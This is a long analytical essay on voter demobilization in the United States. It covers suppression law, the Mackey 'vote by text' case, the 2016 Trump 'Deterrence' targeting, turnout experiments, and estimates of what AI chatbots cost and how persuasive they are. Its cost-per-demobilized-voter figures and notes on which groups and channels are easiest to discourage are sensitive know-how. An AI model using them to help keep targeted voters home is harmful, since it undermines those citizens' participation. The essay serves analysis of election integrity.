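# Whether AI scale and personalization turn lawful voter demobilization into suppression

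## What is voter demobilization, and how much of it is lawful?

Voter demobilization is communication meant to make targeted people less likely to vote, by any means. Election campaigns put most of their visible effort into getting their own supporters to the polls, but they can also gain by keeping the other side's supporters at home. An opposing voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, and one who stays home moves it by one, so a campaign that has given up on persuading someone can still gain if that person doesn't vote.

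The means of demobilizing voters range from murder to ordinary negative advertising. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes how, after Black Americans gained the formal right to vote, their opponents used terror to keep them from exercising it. For at least the past 25 years, people have also used deception to keep voters from the polls, through flyers, automated calls and online posts that misstate when, where or how to vote. Negative advertisements can discourage a candidate's supporters by reminding them of something they dislike about the candidate. Demobilization is generally lawful when it uses no threats, no obstruction and no false statements about how, when or where to vote.

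"Voter suppression" is a harder term because people use it both as a description and as an accusation. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026), a study of Facebook advertisements from 2016, applies it to any strategy that "demobilizes, discourages, or prevents" targeted people from voting. By that definition, a harsh advertisement about a candidate can count as suppression if it is shown to the candidate's own likely supporters. In a narrower sense, suppression means *wrongfully* reducing voting among targeted people, which requires deciding which acts are wrongful. The narrower sense is more useful here because the broader one settles by definition what people disagree about.

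### Four messages to one voter

Denise, an invented voter, is a nurse in Richmond, Virginia. She leans towards the Democratic candidate but votes only in some elections. She receives four messages in the week before election day.

A caller warns a voter that she will lose her job if she goes to the polls. A text message gives her the wrong election date. An advertisement from the rival campaign replays an old remark by the candidate she supports, and she finds it ugly, as the sponsor hoped. A social media post urges her to sit out the election, arguing that neither candidate has earned her vote.

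Any of the four messages might keep Denise at home, and her absence would be worth one vote to the sponsor in each case, but they work differently. The threat attaches a penalty to voting. The lie about the date doesn't make her less willing to vote, but it makes her miss the election. The attack advertisement encourages her to stay home by giving her a reason to care less who wins, without mentioning turnout. The call to abstain openly recommends that she not vote.

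Real messages blend these types. In 2018 and 2020, according to the Brennan Center, operatives falsely told Latino communities online that immigration officers were patrolling polling places, which was both a lie about voting and a threat. In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, posed as a Black American group and bought a Facebook advertisement urging a boycott of the election. The advertisement combined an open call to abstain with a lie about who was behind it. Kim and colleagues report that the agency chose its audience using Facebook's preset interest categories, including Martin Luther King Jr. and African American history.

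### What the statutes reach

Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 clearly covers Denise's threatening caller. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* (2014), forbids any person, whether an official or a private citizen, to "intimidate, threaten, or coerce" anyone for voting or attempting to vote. It also forbids failed attempts at intimidation. Congress had already banned intimidation in the Ku Klux Klan Act after the Civil War and again in 1957. Democracy Docket's *Section 11(b) of the VRA Protects Voters From Intimidation* explains that Congress added the 1965 provision because those laws had not ended intimidation in the segregated South.

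Section 11(b) is a civil provision, so it leads to lawsuits and court orders, not prison. It is also fairly easy to invoke, because a plaintiff need not prove that the defendant meant to intimidate anyone if the conduct has that effect, according to the Brennan Center's *Federal Laws Protecting Against Intimidation and Election Interference*. The 1957 statute, by contrast, requires proof that the defendant's purpose was to interfere with the right to vote, and *Voters Strike Back*, a law review article on intimidation suits, reads it as requiring proof of racial motivation too. Because an intimidating effect is enough under section 11(b), the provision probably reaches some frightening falsehoods, such as the one about immigration officers. It is less likely to reach a false election date, because Denise isn't frightened when she writes the date in her diary, even though she misses the election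 as a result.

The main criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 241, prohibits two or more people from conspiring to "injure, oppress, threaten, or intimidate" someone in the exercise of a federal right, such as voting for president. If the caller who threatened Denise had an accomplice, both could face prosecution. The people behind the false date could be prosecuted under this statute only if tricking a voter counts as "injuring" her in the exercise of her right, which the courts have not settled.

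Some states' laws fill part of the gap. Virginia, Kansas and Minnesota have statutes against false claims about the time, place and manner of elections, so Denise's state forbids texts like the one she received. A bill in Congress, the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, would ban such claims nationally in the 60 days before a federal election if the speaker knows they are false and intends to stop people voting. Several existing laws also require the speaker to know the claim is false. The Brennan Center points out that this requirement is awkward because someone who builds a system to generate false claims may never know what any particular message said.

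None of these statutes prohibits the attack advertisement or the call to abstain, because neither threatens Denise or misinforms her about voting. The sponsor's intent to keep her home doesn't change this, even if the sponsor stated it in an internal memo.

### The "vote by text" case

The case that tested this boundary involved a lie about how to vote. Douglass Mackey, who posted on Twitter as "Ricky Vaughn", had 51,000 followers by September 2016. On 1 November, a week before the presidential election, he posted an image falsely suggesting that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by texting her first name to a number. Shortly after midnight he posted a similar image in Spanish, and on the same day he reposted a third from another account.

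About 5,000 people sent the text. About 98 percent of them got an automatic reply saying the advertisement was not from the Clinton campaign, because the campaign had already noticed such images circulating and alerted its text-messaging supplier. At trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that Mackey's posts had tricked anyone out of voting.

Prosecutors charged Mackey under section 241 in January 2021. A jury convicted him in March 2023, after first reporting that it could not agree, and the judge sentenced him to seven months in prison. On 9 July 2025, in *United States v. Mackey*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal. Many accounts leave out the reversal. Even Kim and colleagues, writing in January 2026, mention only the conviction.

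The court reversed Mackey's conviction because the government had not proved that he conspired with anyone. The jury had evidence that he may have wanted to trick voters, and that other members of the War Room, a private Twitter group he belonged to, had agreed to do so. Members had discussed how to make fake voting instructions convincing, and one of them pleaded guilty and testified. But the group received more than 600 messages a day, only 12 of the messages in evidence concerned the scheme, and the government could not show that Mackey had seen any of the 12. He had posted nothing in the group in the two weeks before his tweets, and he had taken his two images from 4chan, a public message board.

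The court assumed that section 241 covers lies about voting but expressly declined to decide whether it does. It also left state laws on false voting information in place, so the decision is not a licence to tell such lies.

In the Mackey case, prosecutors told the jury that the groups' activity became criminal when their members targeted "the mechanics of voting" instead of an issue or a candidate. Mackey had also posted dozens of tweets suggesting that Clinton would draft young women into the army, which he said were meant to discourage support for her. The government conceded that those tweets were lawful political speech, and that an agreement to spread them would have been lawful too. On this view, organized discouragement is lawful as long as it doesn't target the mechanics of voting.

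The other is that section 241 requires a conspiracy, however many people the false message reaches. Both sides accepted that Mackey, acting by himself, committed no crime under it, whatever he intended. By the same logic, the section would not cover a lone operator who used software to send the false instructions to ten million phones. The Second Circuit suggested, as one possible reason why Congress confined the offence to groups, that a group can often achieve more complex ends than a single criminal could, but that assumption is less secure than it was.

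### The 2016 Trump campaign

Mackey acted independently, but the best-known recent case of a campaign discouraging voters comes from the same election. On 27 October 2016, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published a report by Joshua Green and Sasha Issenberg on Donald Trump's digital operation in San Antonio. An unnamed senior official told them, "We have three major voter suppression operations under way." CBS News' *Trump campaign talks about its "voter suppression" efforts* lists the targets as young women, Black voters, and white liberals like those who had backed Bernie Sanders against Clinton in the primaries.

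The campaign used different material for each group. For Sanders supporters, Trump used a televised debate to bring up Hillary Clinton's past support for a Pacific trade deal. For young women, the campaign featured women who had accused Bill Clinton of sexual assault. For Black voters, it revived Hillary Clinton's 1996 remark about "super predators" and ran it on Facebook and on radio stations with large Black audiences. The passage quoted in The Week's *Trump senior official says campaign is actively trying to 'suppress' voters* describes the aim as discouraging infrequent Black voters, particularly in Florida. *Trump's Digital Team Orchestrating "Three Major Voter Suppression Operations"* (Morris, 2016) reports a narrower effort that sent residents of Miami's Little Haiti criticism of the Clinton Foundation's work in Haiti.

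Everything on this list is an attack on a candidate. The reporting does not show the campaign threatening anyone, giving a false polling date, or explicitly telling people to stay home. The official called this conduct "voter suppression", although no suppression statute covers it.

The campaign disowned the phrase. On the day of publication, its spokesman Jason Miller told CNN (2016) that whoever had said it was either unqualified to speak or "had no idea what they were talking about". Mike Pence, Trump's running mate, called the language offensive and said the campaign wanted every eligible American to vote. Brad Parscale, who ran the digital operation, answered questions under oath in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Brad Parscale* (2017). He denied targeting African Americans on digital platforms, but said the Republican National Committee, which had done most of the targeting,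 could possibly have done so. When a member asked whether he had discouraged particular groups from voting, he replied, "I don't believe so."

In September 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News obtained what it described as the campaign's own database, with records on almost 200 million Americans. Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues, who led the investigation, found that an algorithm had sorted millions of voters in 16 contested states into eight "audiences", one of them named "Deterrence". The campaign's chief data scientist had publicly described that audience as people the campaign "hope don't show up to vote". It included 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people were 32 percent of the population and 61 percent of the Deterrence group. In Wisconsin, they were 5.4 percent of the population and 17 percent of the group.

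CNN (2020) had not seen the leaked data and could not verify it, and the Trump campaign called the story "fake news". If the database is genuine, its category named Deterrence is strong evidence of purpose, but the database is weaker evidence that the campaign selected voters by race. Exit polls gave Clinton 89 percent of the Black vote, so a model built only to identify firm Clinton supporters would have selected large numbers of Black voters without using race as an input. Parscale's denial and the lopsided figures could, in principle, both be true. Rabkin and colleagues saw a separate, confidential document that is harder to reconcile with his account. In it, Cambridge Analytica, the data firm working for the campaign, recorded spending $55,000 in Georgia to show the "super predator" video to African Americans. Parscale had said in FRONTLINE's *Brad Parscale, Trump’s 2020 Campaign Manager,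 Calls Facebook Ad Policy “A Gift”* (2018) that he didn't think the campaign had ever run that advertisement.

The leak establishes very little about exposure, meaning whether a person saw or engaged with a message. The database records only how voters were labeled, although news reports soon described the campaign as "targeting" 3.5 million Black voters with negative advertisements. Facebook kept no public archive of political advertisements in 2016, so finding out which ones people in the Deterrence group received would require the company's records or the campaign's. Black turnout fell in 2016, for the first time in a presidential election in 20 years, but Barack Obama was also no longer on the ballot, and a Channel 4 presenter conceded to CNN that the effect of the advertisements was "impossible to measure".

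### Lawful and legitimate

Even if the whole account is accurate, the campaign broke none of the statutes described above, and CNN noted that the targeting it used was legal and common. The campaign's conduct could still have been wrong. Here, an act is legitimate if it is morally acceptable in a democratic contest, and many lawful acts are not. For example, a candidate who breaks a solemn promise to a rival acts wrongly but commits no crime. Governments may also have good reason to leave some bad political conduct unpunished, because letting officials police it would harm free speech, and that harm would be worse than the conduct itself.

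Observers disagreed about whether the Trump campaign's 2016 effort was voter suppression. *The Trump Campaign Is Not Engaged in Voter Suppression* (2016), a commentary by Kevin Drum in Mother Jones, a magazine critical of Trump, classed it as familiar negative campaigning. Jamal Watkins of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, called it a modern suppression campaign when Channel 4 showed him the data. He said his group also keeps files on voters but uses them to encourage people to take part. Using them to choose whom to keep at home seemed to him a departure from the idea of democracy.

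Drum and Watkins do not really disagree about the facts. Drum's judgement fits the messages, which were attacks of a kind voters see in every election. Watkins objects to their purpose and to the sorting of voters that served it, and he could accept that each advertisement would have been unremarkable if shown to the whole country. But nearly all negative advertising aims partly to discourage opposing voters, so if the purpose alone makes it wrong, much accepted campaigning is wrong too. Some other feature must distinguish the objectionable cases, and the ones usually proposed are the operation's size, its low cost and how closely it is tailored to its targets.

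### Scale, cost and personalization

People tend to run these together, and the 2016 campaign shows why they should not.

Scale is the number of people a campaign's messages reach. That number is unknown for the Deterrence effort. The 3.5 million figure counts Black voters who were given a label in a file, and far fewer people could have seen anything because of that label.

Cost per message is what the campaign pays to write and deliver one message. The Trump campaign reportedly spent £44 million on Facebook advertisements and posted almost six million versions of them, which comes to about £7.50 per version. That money bought space in people's feeds. Writing the versions was a separate expense, so a campaign can cut its writing costs almost to nothing and still pay full price for delivery.

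Personalization means changing a message to fit the individual who receives it, whereas microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to choose *who* receives a message. The 2016 campaign did a great deal of microtargeting. Parscale told FRONTLINE that his team could combine voting records, polling and consumer data to find, say, everyone in one part of Ohio who wanted a border wall and trade reform, and then show them an advertisement on trade and immigration. But everyone in such an audience could get the same advertisement. The campaign's six million versions were mostly not personalized. By Parscale's account, the team might produce 50,000 advertisements with only "very, very small nuances" between them. The Little Haiti messages came closer to personalization, but they were addressed to a neighbourhood rather than to individuals.

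Scale, cost and personalization can vary independently. A national television spot has enormous scale and a low cost per viewer, but no personalization. A long handwritten letter from a neighbour who knows what Denise worries about is as personal as a message can be, but it reaches one person and takes an evening to write. Suppose the rival campaign could send Denise and several million others an attack on their own candidate, each as well tailored as that letter, for a fraction of a cent in writing costs. Her position under section 11(b), section 241 and Virginia's law on false voting information would be the same as it was with the single crude advertisement, because none of these laws makes a message unlawful based on how many people received it, what it cost to write, or how well its author knew the reader.

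## Do discouraging messages keep people from voting?

If lawful discouragement doesn't work, sending it to more people does little harm to turnout. Suppose the rival campaign shows its attack advertisement to Denise and five million others who lean her way. If it keeps one viewer in a hundred home, 50,000 fewer people vote, but it may keep almost no one home. Political scientists have argued for more than 30 years about which is closer to the truth.

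### Attack advertising

In the early 1990s, Stephen Ansolabehere, Shanto Iyengar and two colleagues showed people a television news broadcast with a political advertisement in the commercial break, and varied only the advertisement's tone. Viewers who saw the negative version were about five percentage points less likely to say they intended to vote. The researchers then found that turnout in the 1992 Senate elections was lower where the campaigns had been more negative. In *Going Negative* (1995), Ansolabehere and Iyengar concluded that attack advertisements reduce turnout.

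Other researchers found no effect, or the reverse. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues review the dispute in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023). An analysis of the 1990 Senate campaigns linked negativity to higher turnout. Paul Freedman and Kenneth Goldstein used people's television habits to estimate how many negative advertisements each person had seen, and also concluded that these advertisements increase turnout. The effect is hard to measure partly because campaigns buy most of their advertising in close races, which draw more voters anyway. A laboratory experiment avoids that problem, but it measures what people say shortly after watching one advertisement, and many people who say they will vote don't.

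In a 2007 meta-analysis, Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner found no reliable evidence that negative campaigning lowers turnout, although it did slightly reduce people's trust in government and their sense that they could influence it.

An average effect near zero could still mean that attacks keep some people home and prompt others to vote. Yanna Krupnikov argued in 2011 that attacks keep people from voting only when they target a candidate the voter has already chosen. A voter who is still deciding can use an attack to rule a candidate out. One who has already chosen now has a reason to doubt her candidate, but may not be willing to vote for anyone else. If Krupnikov is right, the pooled average is a poor guide to the effect of attacks that a campaign shows to the other side's supporters in late October.

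Stout and Baker (2021) tested a discouraging message in *The Super-Predator Effect*, named after the remark that the Trump campaign revived in 2016. In a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample, Black respondents became less enthusiastic about voting after seeing evidence of racism within the party they preferred, but White and Latino respondents did not. The message seemed to work by making the party look less empathetic, and Stout and Baker suggest that evidence of outreach to minority communities could counter it. Because they measured enthusiasm rather than turnout, the experiment doesn't show whether the message would keep people from voting.

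### Tracking Facebook advertisements in 2016

Kim and colleagues had a record of the advertisements each person saw, which the television researchers lacked. About 13,500 members of a commercial survey panel installed a browser tool that copied the advertisements shown to them between 28 September 2016 and election day, and 10,441 of them also answered a survey about their politics and background. A data firm then looked participants up in state voter files, and the main turnout comparison covers about 8,550 of them. Voter files are better at showing who voted than who stayed home, because a person missing from the file may have moved or changed names. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate turnout in the unknown cases.

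To find suppression advertisements, the team built a dictionary of terms from known Russian examples and had human coders check the results. They counted 59,771 advertisements in four categories: calls to boycott the election, deception, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from the recipient's own side. Boycott calls were the most common, according to Barncard's University of Wisconsin article on the study, *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. All the advertisements came from groups that had filed no reports with the federal election or tax authorities, so the results do not cover the Trump campaign's own advertising.

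Non-white people living in mostly non-white counties of battleground states saw nearly ten times as many of the advertisements as white people in mostly white counties elsewhere. Comparing turnout between people who saw the advertisements and people who didn't would therefore mix up the effect of the advertisements with other differences between the groups.

Kim and colleagues dealt with this by *entropy balancing*, which gives some people in the unexposed group more weight than others. For example, if Black residents of swing states made up a fifth of the exposed group but only a tenth of the unexposed group, each of them in the unexposed group would count about double. The method looks for weights that make the two groups match on many characteristics at once, while keeping the weights as even as possible. Kim and colleagues balanced 35 characteristics, including race, income, party and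 voting history. Any remaining difference in turnout should not come from those 35, but it could come from a characteristic that nobody measured.

After balancing, turnout was 67.75 percent in the unexposed group and 65.89 percent in the exposed group, a gap of 1.86 percentage points, or about one person in 54. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported statistics, is about 0.5 to 3.2 points. When the researchers compared only pairs of people who were identical on all 35 characteristics, the gap was 5.7 points, but matching this strictly discards most of the sample.

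### How far to trust the estimate

Kim and colleagues point out that Facebook users don't choose their advertisements, so the exposed group did not select itself, but advertisers still chose whom to target. A sponsor that uses Facebook's data on what people click to find disaffected Democrats will tend to reach people who were already less likely to vote. Researchers compared statistical corrections for this kind of selection with randomized trials of Facebook advertising and found that the corrected estimates can be far from the true effect, even with rich data on each user.

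Kim and colleagues estimated how strong a hidden difference between the groups would need to be to explain the gap, and judged one that strong unlikely. They also ran a placebo test on turnout in 2012, before the advertisements existed, and found little sign of a spurious effect, though the weights had already evened out the groups' voting histories, which made the test easier to pass. A browser tool would normally miss advertisements in Facebook's phone app, so some people in the "unexposed" group had probably seen the same material, which would make the measured gap too small.

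The choice of comparison group matters more. The unexposed group combined people who saw other political advertisements with people who saw none. When Kim and colleagues compared the exposed group with each of these separately, neither difference was statistically significant. Smaller groups give noisier results, so this doesn't show that the advertisements had no effect. A frequent Facebook user in a swing state would have seen plenty of political advertising anyway, so the fairest comparison for that user is probably with people who saw other political advertisements. The exposed group voted less than those people did, but chance could explain the difference.

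The way ads were classified is also a problem, because the same attack on Clinton counted as suppression if a Democrat saw it but not if a Republican did. A Democrat was therefore in the exposed group partly because an advertiser thought she might be receptive to attacks on Clinton, which may be a sign that she was wavering.

The 1.86-point estimate also combines lawful attacks and third-party promotion with deception and with boycott calls, some of them from Russian operatives, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap, if any, came from messages a domestic campaign could lawfully send under its own name.

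The estimates for targeted groups are much larger. The turnout gap between exposed and unexposed people was 5.8 points among residents of battleground states, 7.5 points among non-white people in those states, and 17.3 points among non-white people in the mostly non-white counties of those states. An effect of 17.3 points would be larger than the national turnout gap between white and non-white people in 2016, about 12 points. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error for some of these groups are wide.

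The most widely repeated figure, 14.2 points, compares non-white people in mostly non-white battleground counties who saw the advertisements with white people in mostly white counties of other states who did not. These groups differ in race and place as well as exposure, and would probably have voted at different rates even without the advertisements, so the figure doesn't measure the advertisements' effect.

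Kim and colleagues also say that the average gap amounts to 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. The 4.7 million figure is 1.86 percent of about 253 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States at the time, so the calculation treats every adult, including noncitizens, as having seen at least one of these advertisements. If only a fifth had, the gap would amount to about 940,000 fewer votes, assuming the advertisements caused all of it. The same inflated base seems to explain why they put Clinton's popular-vote lead at 4.9 million when it was about 2.9 million.

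Kim told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper at the University of Wisconsin, that the study was "a smoking gun that closes and ends the discussion". But the paper describes the average effect as small and cautions that observational data limit conclusions about cause. The evidence supports this more careful reading. People who saw these advertisements voted slightly less often, and the advertisements may be part of the reason.

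### Two million voters and $8.9 million

A 2020 advertising campaign by Acronym, a left-leaning organization, provides a much cleaner test. Over eight months, Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. Before the campaign began, it randomly selected some voters who would see none of the ads and left the rest eligible to see them. Random selection meant researchers did not need to guess which characteristics to balance when comparing the two groups.

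Aggarwal and colleagues compared the turnout of just under two million voters, about 288,000 of whom Acronym had held out as a control group. The campaign had targeted people with middling support for Trump and little interest in politics. Voters in the treatment group whom the platforms could identify saw an average of 754 of its advertisements. This level of exposure answers a common complaint that campaign experiments test too little advertising to matter.

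The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. The estimate was a fall of 0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12, so the true effect was probably within about a quarter of a point of that figure. But turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, and the 0.7-point difference between the groups was statistically significant.

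The result relevant to demobilization, the fall among Trump leaners, is the less certain one. The estimated fall was 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.3, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 0.3. The estimate covers everyone Acronym meant to reach, but Facebook could match only about 60 percent of them to accounts. Dividing by that share gives a fall of about half a point among those it could reach. At $4.46 of advertising per person reached, Acronym would have spent roughly $900 for each Trump leaner the ads kept from voting.

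Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook advertising in 2016 could not plausibly have moved turnout enough to change the result. Their experiment gives good reason to doubt that ordinary digital advertising has large effects. It is weaker evidence about the ads that Kim and colleagues tracked, because Acronym tried to change minds, largely with promoted news stories, and did not urge a boycott while posing as a member of the audience's community. The experiment also left out committed Trump supporters, whom attacks on Trump might have affected differently, and the researchers had to exclude everyone over 55 because some records were lost.

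Later checks have mostly upheld the results. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* makes five corrections, none of which affects a conclusion. In *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis and confirmed the estimates. They also used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups of people who respond differently, and found larger average effects that were statistically significant. They attribute the difference to the method and don't dispute the original findings, but it makes the conclusion that there was no average effect a little less certain.

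### Taking the advertisements away

Another way to measure the effect of political advertising is to remove it. Allcott, Gentzkow, Kim and colleagues did this with Meta, which owns both platforms studied in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political ads with other ads in the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers. The experiment had 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including a control group whose feeds Meta didn't change.

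The researchers found no detectable effect on turnout overall, among Democrats, or among Republicans. They also found no sign that Black and Hispanic participants responded differently from others, which is some evidence against very large effects on minority voters.

The Facebook experiment detected no effect of political advertisements on turnout, but it could have missed one. According to voter records, users who saw the usual political advertisements voted at a rate 0.9 points lower than those who saw none, with a confidence interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.3 points higher. (The paper's table labels these numbers as percentage points but prints them as shares, so 0.9 points appears as 0.009.) That interval includes both zero and the 1.86-point decrease that Kim and colleagues found. Allcott and colleagues designed the experiment to detect an effect of 1.5 points on self-reported turnout,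 so it was likely to miss effects of a few tenths of a point.

Most of the advertisements that Meta removed were also not discouraging. Campaigns mainly advertised to their own supporters, most often to ask for money. The paper's figures imply that the average Democrat on Facebook saw only about seven pro-Republican presidential advertisements in the six weeks. The experiment shows that the ordinary mix of political advertising does not drive large numbers of people away from the polls, but it can't show what would happen if a campaign filled Denise's feed with attacks on her candidate.

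Earlier experiments had similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) describe tests of geographically targeted Facebook advertisements in 2012 and 2013, in which the estimated effects on turnout were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

### Effects that run against intention

To test this directly, researchers would send randomly chosen voters messages urging them not to vote, then count how many stayed home. If the messages worked, the experiment would keep people from voting, so researchers have good reason not to run it. Some of the best evidence that a short message can lower turnout therefore comes from accidents.

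For *Email mobilization*, Rivera, Hughes and Gell-Redman emailed randomly chosen Florida voters the day before the 2016 election. The email came from a political science professor's university address, with the subject line "Please Remember to Vote Tomorrow". The researchers expected it to raise turnout, but turnout was 0.53 percentage points lower among people assigned to get the email than among those assigned to get nothing. The analysis covered 328,181 voters and left out those who had already voted in person. The difference was 2.17 points among Black voters, 0.97 among Latino voters and 0.31 among white voters, though chance could explain the result for white voters. The researchers estimated that the email led to up to 1,389 fewer votes.

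The researchers can't say why this happened. About 700 people replied, many of them anxiously, and the researchers' best guess is that an unexpected message from a stranger added to the stress of a hostile election. They also suggest that some Black voters distrusted an academic researcher with no connection to them. The result is surprising and comes from one state, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact size of the effect. But the experiment was large and randomized, and a single friendly reminder appears to have lowered Black turnout more than hundreds of attack ads lowered turnout among Trump leaners.

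Other efforts to encourage voting have backfired too. *The effect of priming racial in-group norms of participation* reports a field experiment in which Black recipients became less likely to vote after receiving get-out-the-vote messages that stressed Black voters' disadvantage in political competition with white voters. Keane and Nickerson (2017) discuss a message that lowered turnout, sent by Voto Latino, a group that encourages young Latinos to take part in politics. They suggest that telling people how few of their peers vote can make staying home seem normal.

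Openly threatening people's right to vote may make them more likely to vote. In 2012, Florida tried to remove suspected non-citizens from its voter rolls and formally challenged the registrations of some of them. Biggers and Smith (2018), in *Does threatening their franchise make registered voters more likely to participate?*, compared the suspects the state challenged with those it did not. The two groups had voted at similar rates in earlier elections, but the challenged group became more likely to vote, particularly its Hispanic members. Biggers and Smith attribute this to psychological reactance, the tendency to assert a freedom when someone seems to be taking it away.

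Reactance depends on noticing the threat. The Florida registrants knew that the state was questioning their right to vote, but Denise sees no such threat in the attack advertisement. Quiet discouragement may therefore avoid the backlash that an open attack on voting rights provokes, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

### What size of effect to assume

It is reasonable to assume that a sustained digital campaign of ordinary attack advertising lowers turnout by zero to half a percentage point among the people it reaches who lean towards the candidate under attack. The upper figure comes from the Acronym experiment, adjusted for people Facebook could not match. It reflects months of repeated advertising, and a single advertisement probably has a smaller effect.

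A pessimistic estimate is that messages aimed at people who are especially easy to discourage lower their turnout by about two percentage points. The Florida emails lowered Black turnout by about that much, and the average gap in the 2016 Facebook study is similar, although neither result comes from lawful attack advertising alone. No experiment supports the estimates of 14 and 17 points, so they are a poor basis for an argument. None of these estimates covers conversations with AI systems or messages written for one reader, which could have larger effects.

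These estimates apply to people who see the messages. If all five million voters in Denise's position saw the rival campaign's attacks, a half-point drop in turnout would mean 25,000 fewer votes, and a two-point drop would mean 100,000 fewer. If only a tenth of them saw the attacks, the losses would be 2,500 and 10,000.

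## What does AI change about the cost, tailoring and force of a message?

People wrote nearly all the advertisements and emails whose effects on turnout researchers have measured. An AI system might lower turnout further because it writes more cheaply, because it can fit each message to its reader, or because its arguments are more persuasive than those in an advertisement. Little of the evidence on these possibilities concerns voting, and almost none concerns persuading people not to vote.

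### Producing a message and getting it read

In December 2025, MIT Technology Review published an estimate that someone could generate AI exchanges for every registered voter in the United States for less than $1 million, or roughly half a cent for each of about 174 million voters. The true figure may be higher. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) paid about five cents in computing costs for each real conversation between a voter and a chatbot. At that price, one conversation with every registered voter would cost $8.7 million. A presidential campaign could afford either sum, and Acronym spent about the larger one on advertising in five states in 2020.

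The rival campaign could not afford to do the same with human writers. If it paid people $30 an hour to write six letters an hour, a separate letter for Denise and each of the five million voters like her would cost $25 million in total and take 400 people about a year. At the two prices above, an AI system could write them for between $25,000 and $250,000. The saving is largest for personalized messages, because a campaign that shows everyone the same advertisement only has to write it once.

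These figures leave out the cost of delivery. Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. Most research on AI persuasion pays people to sit through the message, so it measures only the second step. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of the first step.

The researchers first bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 on the advertisements and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which $3.63 was advertising and five cents was computing. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost per conversation to $2.64, and recruiting on Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, lowered it to $2.39.

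Chen and colleagues used their own survey experiment to estimate the cost per persuaded voter. In that experiment, a conversation still had an effect of about five percentage points weeks later, or one person persuaded for every 20 conversations. That works out to between $48 and $74 per person persuaded, compared with their estimate of $100 for ordinary video advertising. A "persuaded voter" here is one more person who agrees with a policy, such as letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower rate of college tuition. The experiments did not measure whether anyone voted.

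AI's apparent cost advantage in this comparison depends heavily on how much of its effect each method is assumed to lose outside a survey. People give advertisements less attention in ordinary life than in a survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1 percent, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, advertising costs about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100, far less than the chatbot. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start, so the chatbot's estimated effect should be reduced by less, but it should probably still be reduced. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated it.

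Ordinary advertising is also much easier to expand than chatbot conversations. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot, fewer than one in a hundred. At that rate, a campaign that wanted conversations with five million voters would have to show its invitation to about 565 million people, more than live in the United States. Prolific couldn't supply five million voters either, because it has only around 110,000 active American users. A YouTube campaign can reach an estimated 42 million people in a month without asking any of them to opt in.

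So AI does little to reduce the cost of reaching voters through paid advertising or opt-in conversations. It matters more where delivery is already nearly free, as with email, social media posts and replies to other people's posts. The Florida researchers who accidentally lowered turnout in 2016 did it with email. Writing can be a large part of the total cost in these channels, and a campaign that no longer has to pay for it can send each recipient a different message. Chen and colleagues did not test this use, but they say that flooding social media may be more cost-effective than chatbots. However, cheap messages also compete with each other for attention, and Denise would not read ten times as many emails if she received ten times as many.

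### The force of an AI conversation

Once people are paying attention, AI is about as persuasive as good campaign material. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot arguing about tuition for undocumented immigrants with a three-minute video of a teacher on the same subject, chosen because it had worked unusually well in earlier research. Both raised support by about 13 points immediately, and the effect shrank to about five points weeks later. The second experiment, with 5,267 people and three different issues, compared the chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot again did no better, and the advertisements did slightly better on one measure.

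That is impressive for the advertisements, given that the typical chatbot conversation ran to five replies and some 280 words. The comparison may also be out of date, because Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are far more capable, but it is less clear how much more persuasive they are. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models on 707 political issues in a study that *Science* published in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that persuasiveness in that study rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. At that pace, a model with a hundred times the computing power gains about three points, which is useful to a campaign but doesn't make the model far more persuasive than a good advertisement.

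All these experiments measured opinions about policies. They didn't test whether an AI can keep someone from voting, but one large experiment comes close to testing that.

### An AI that argued against voting

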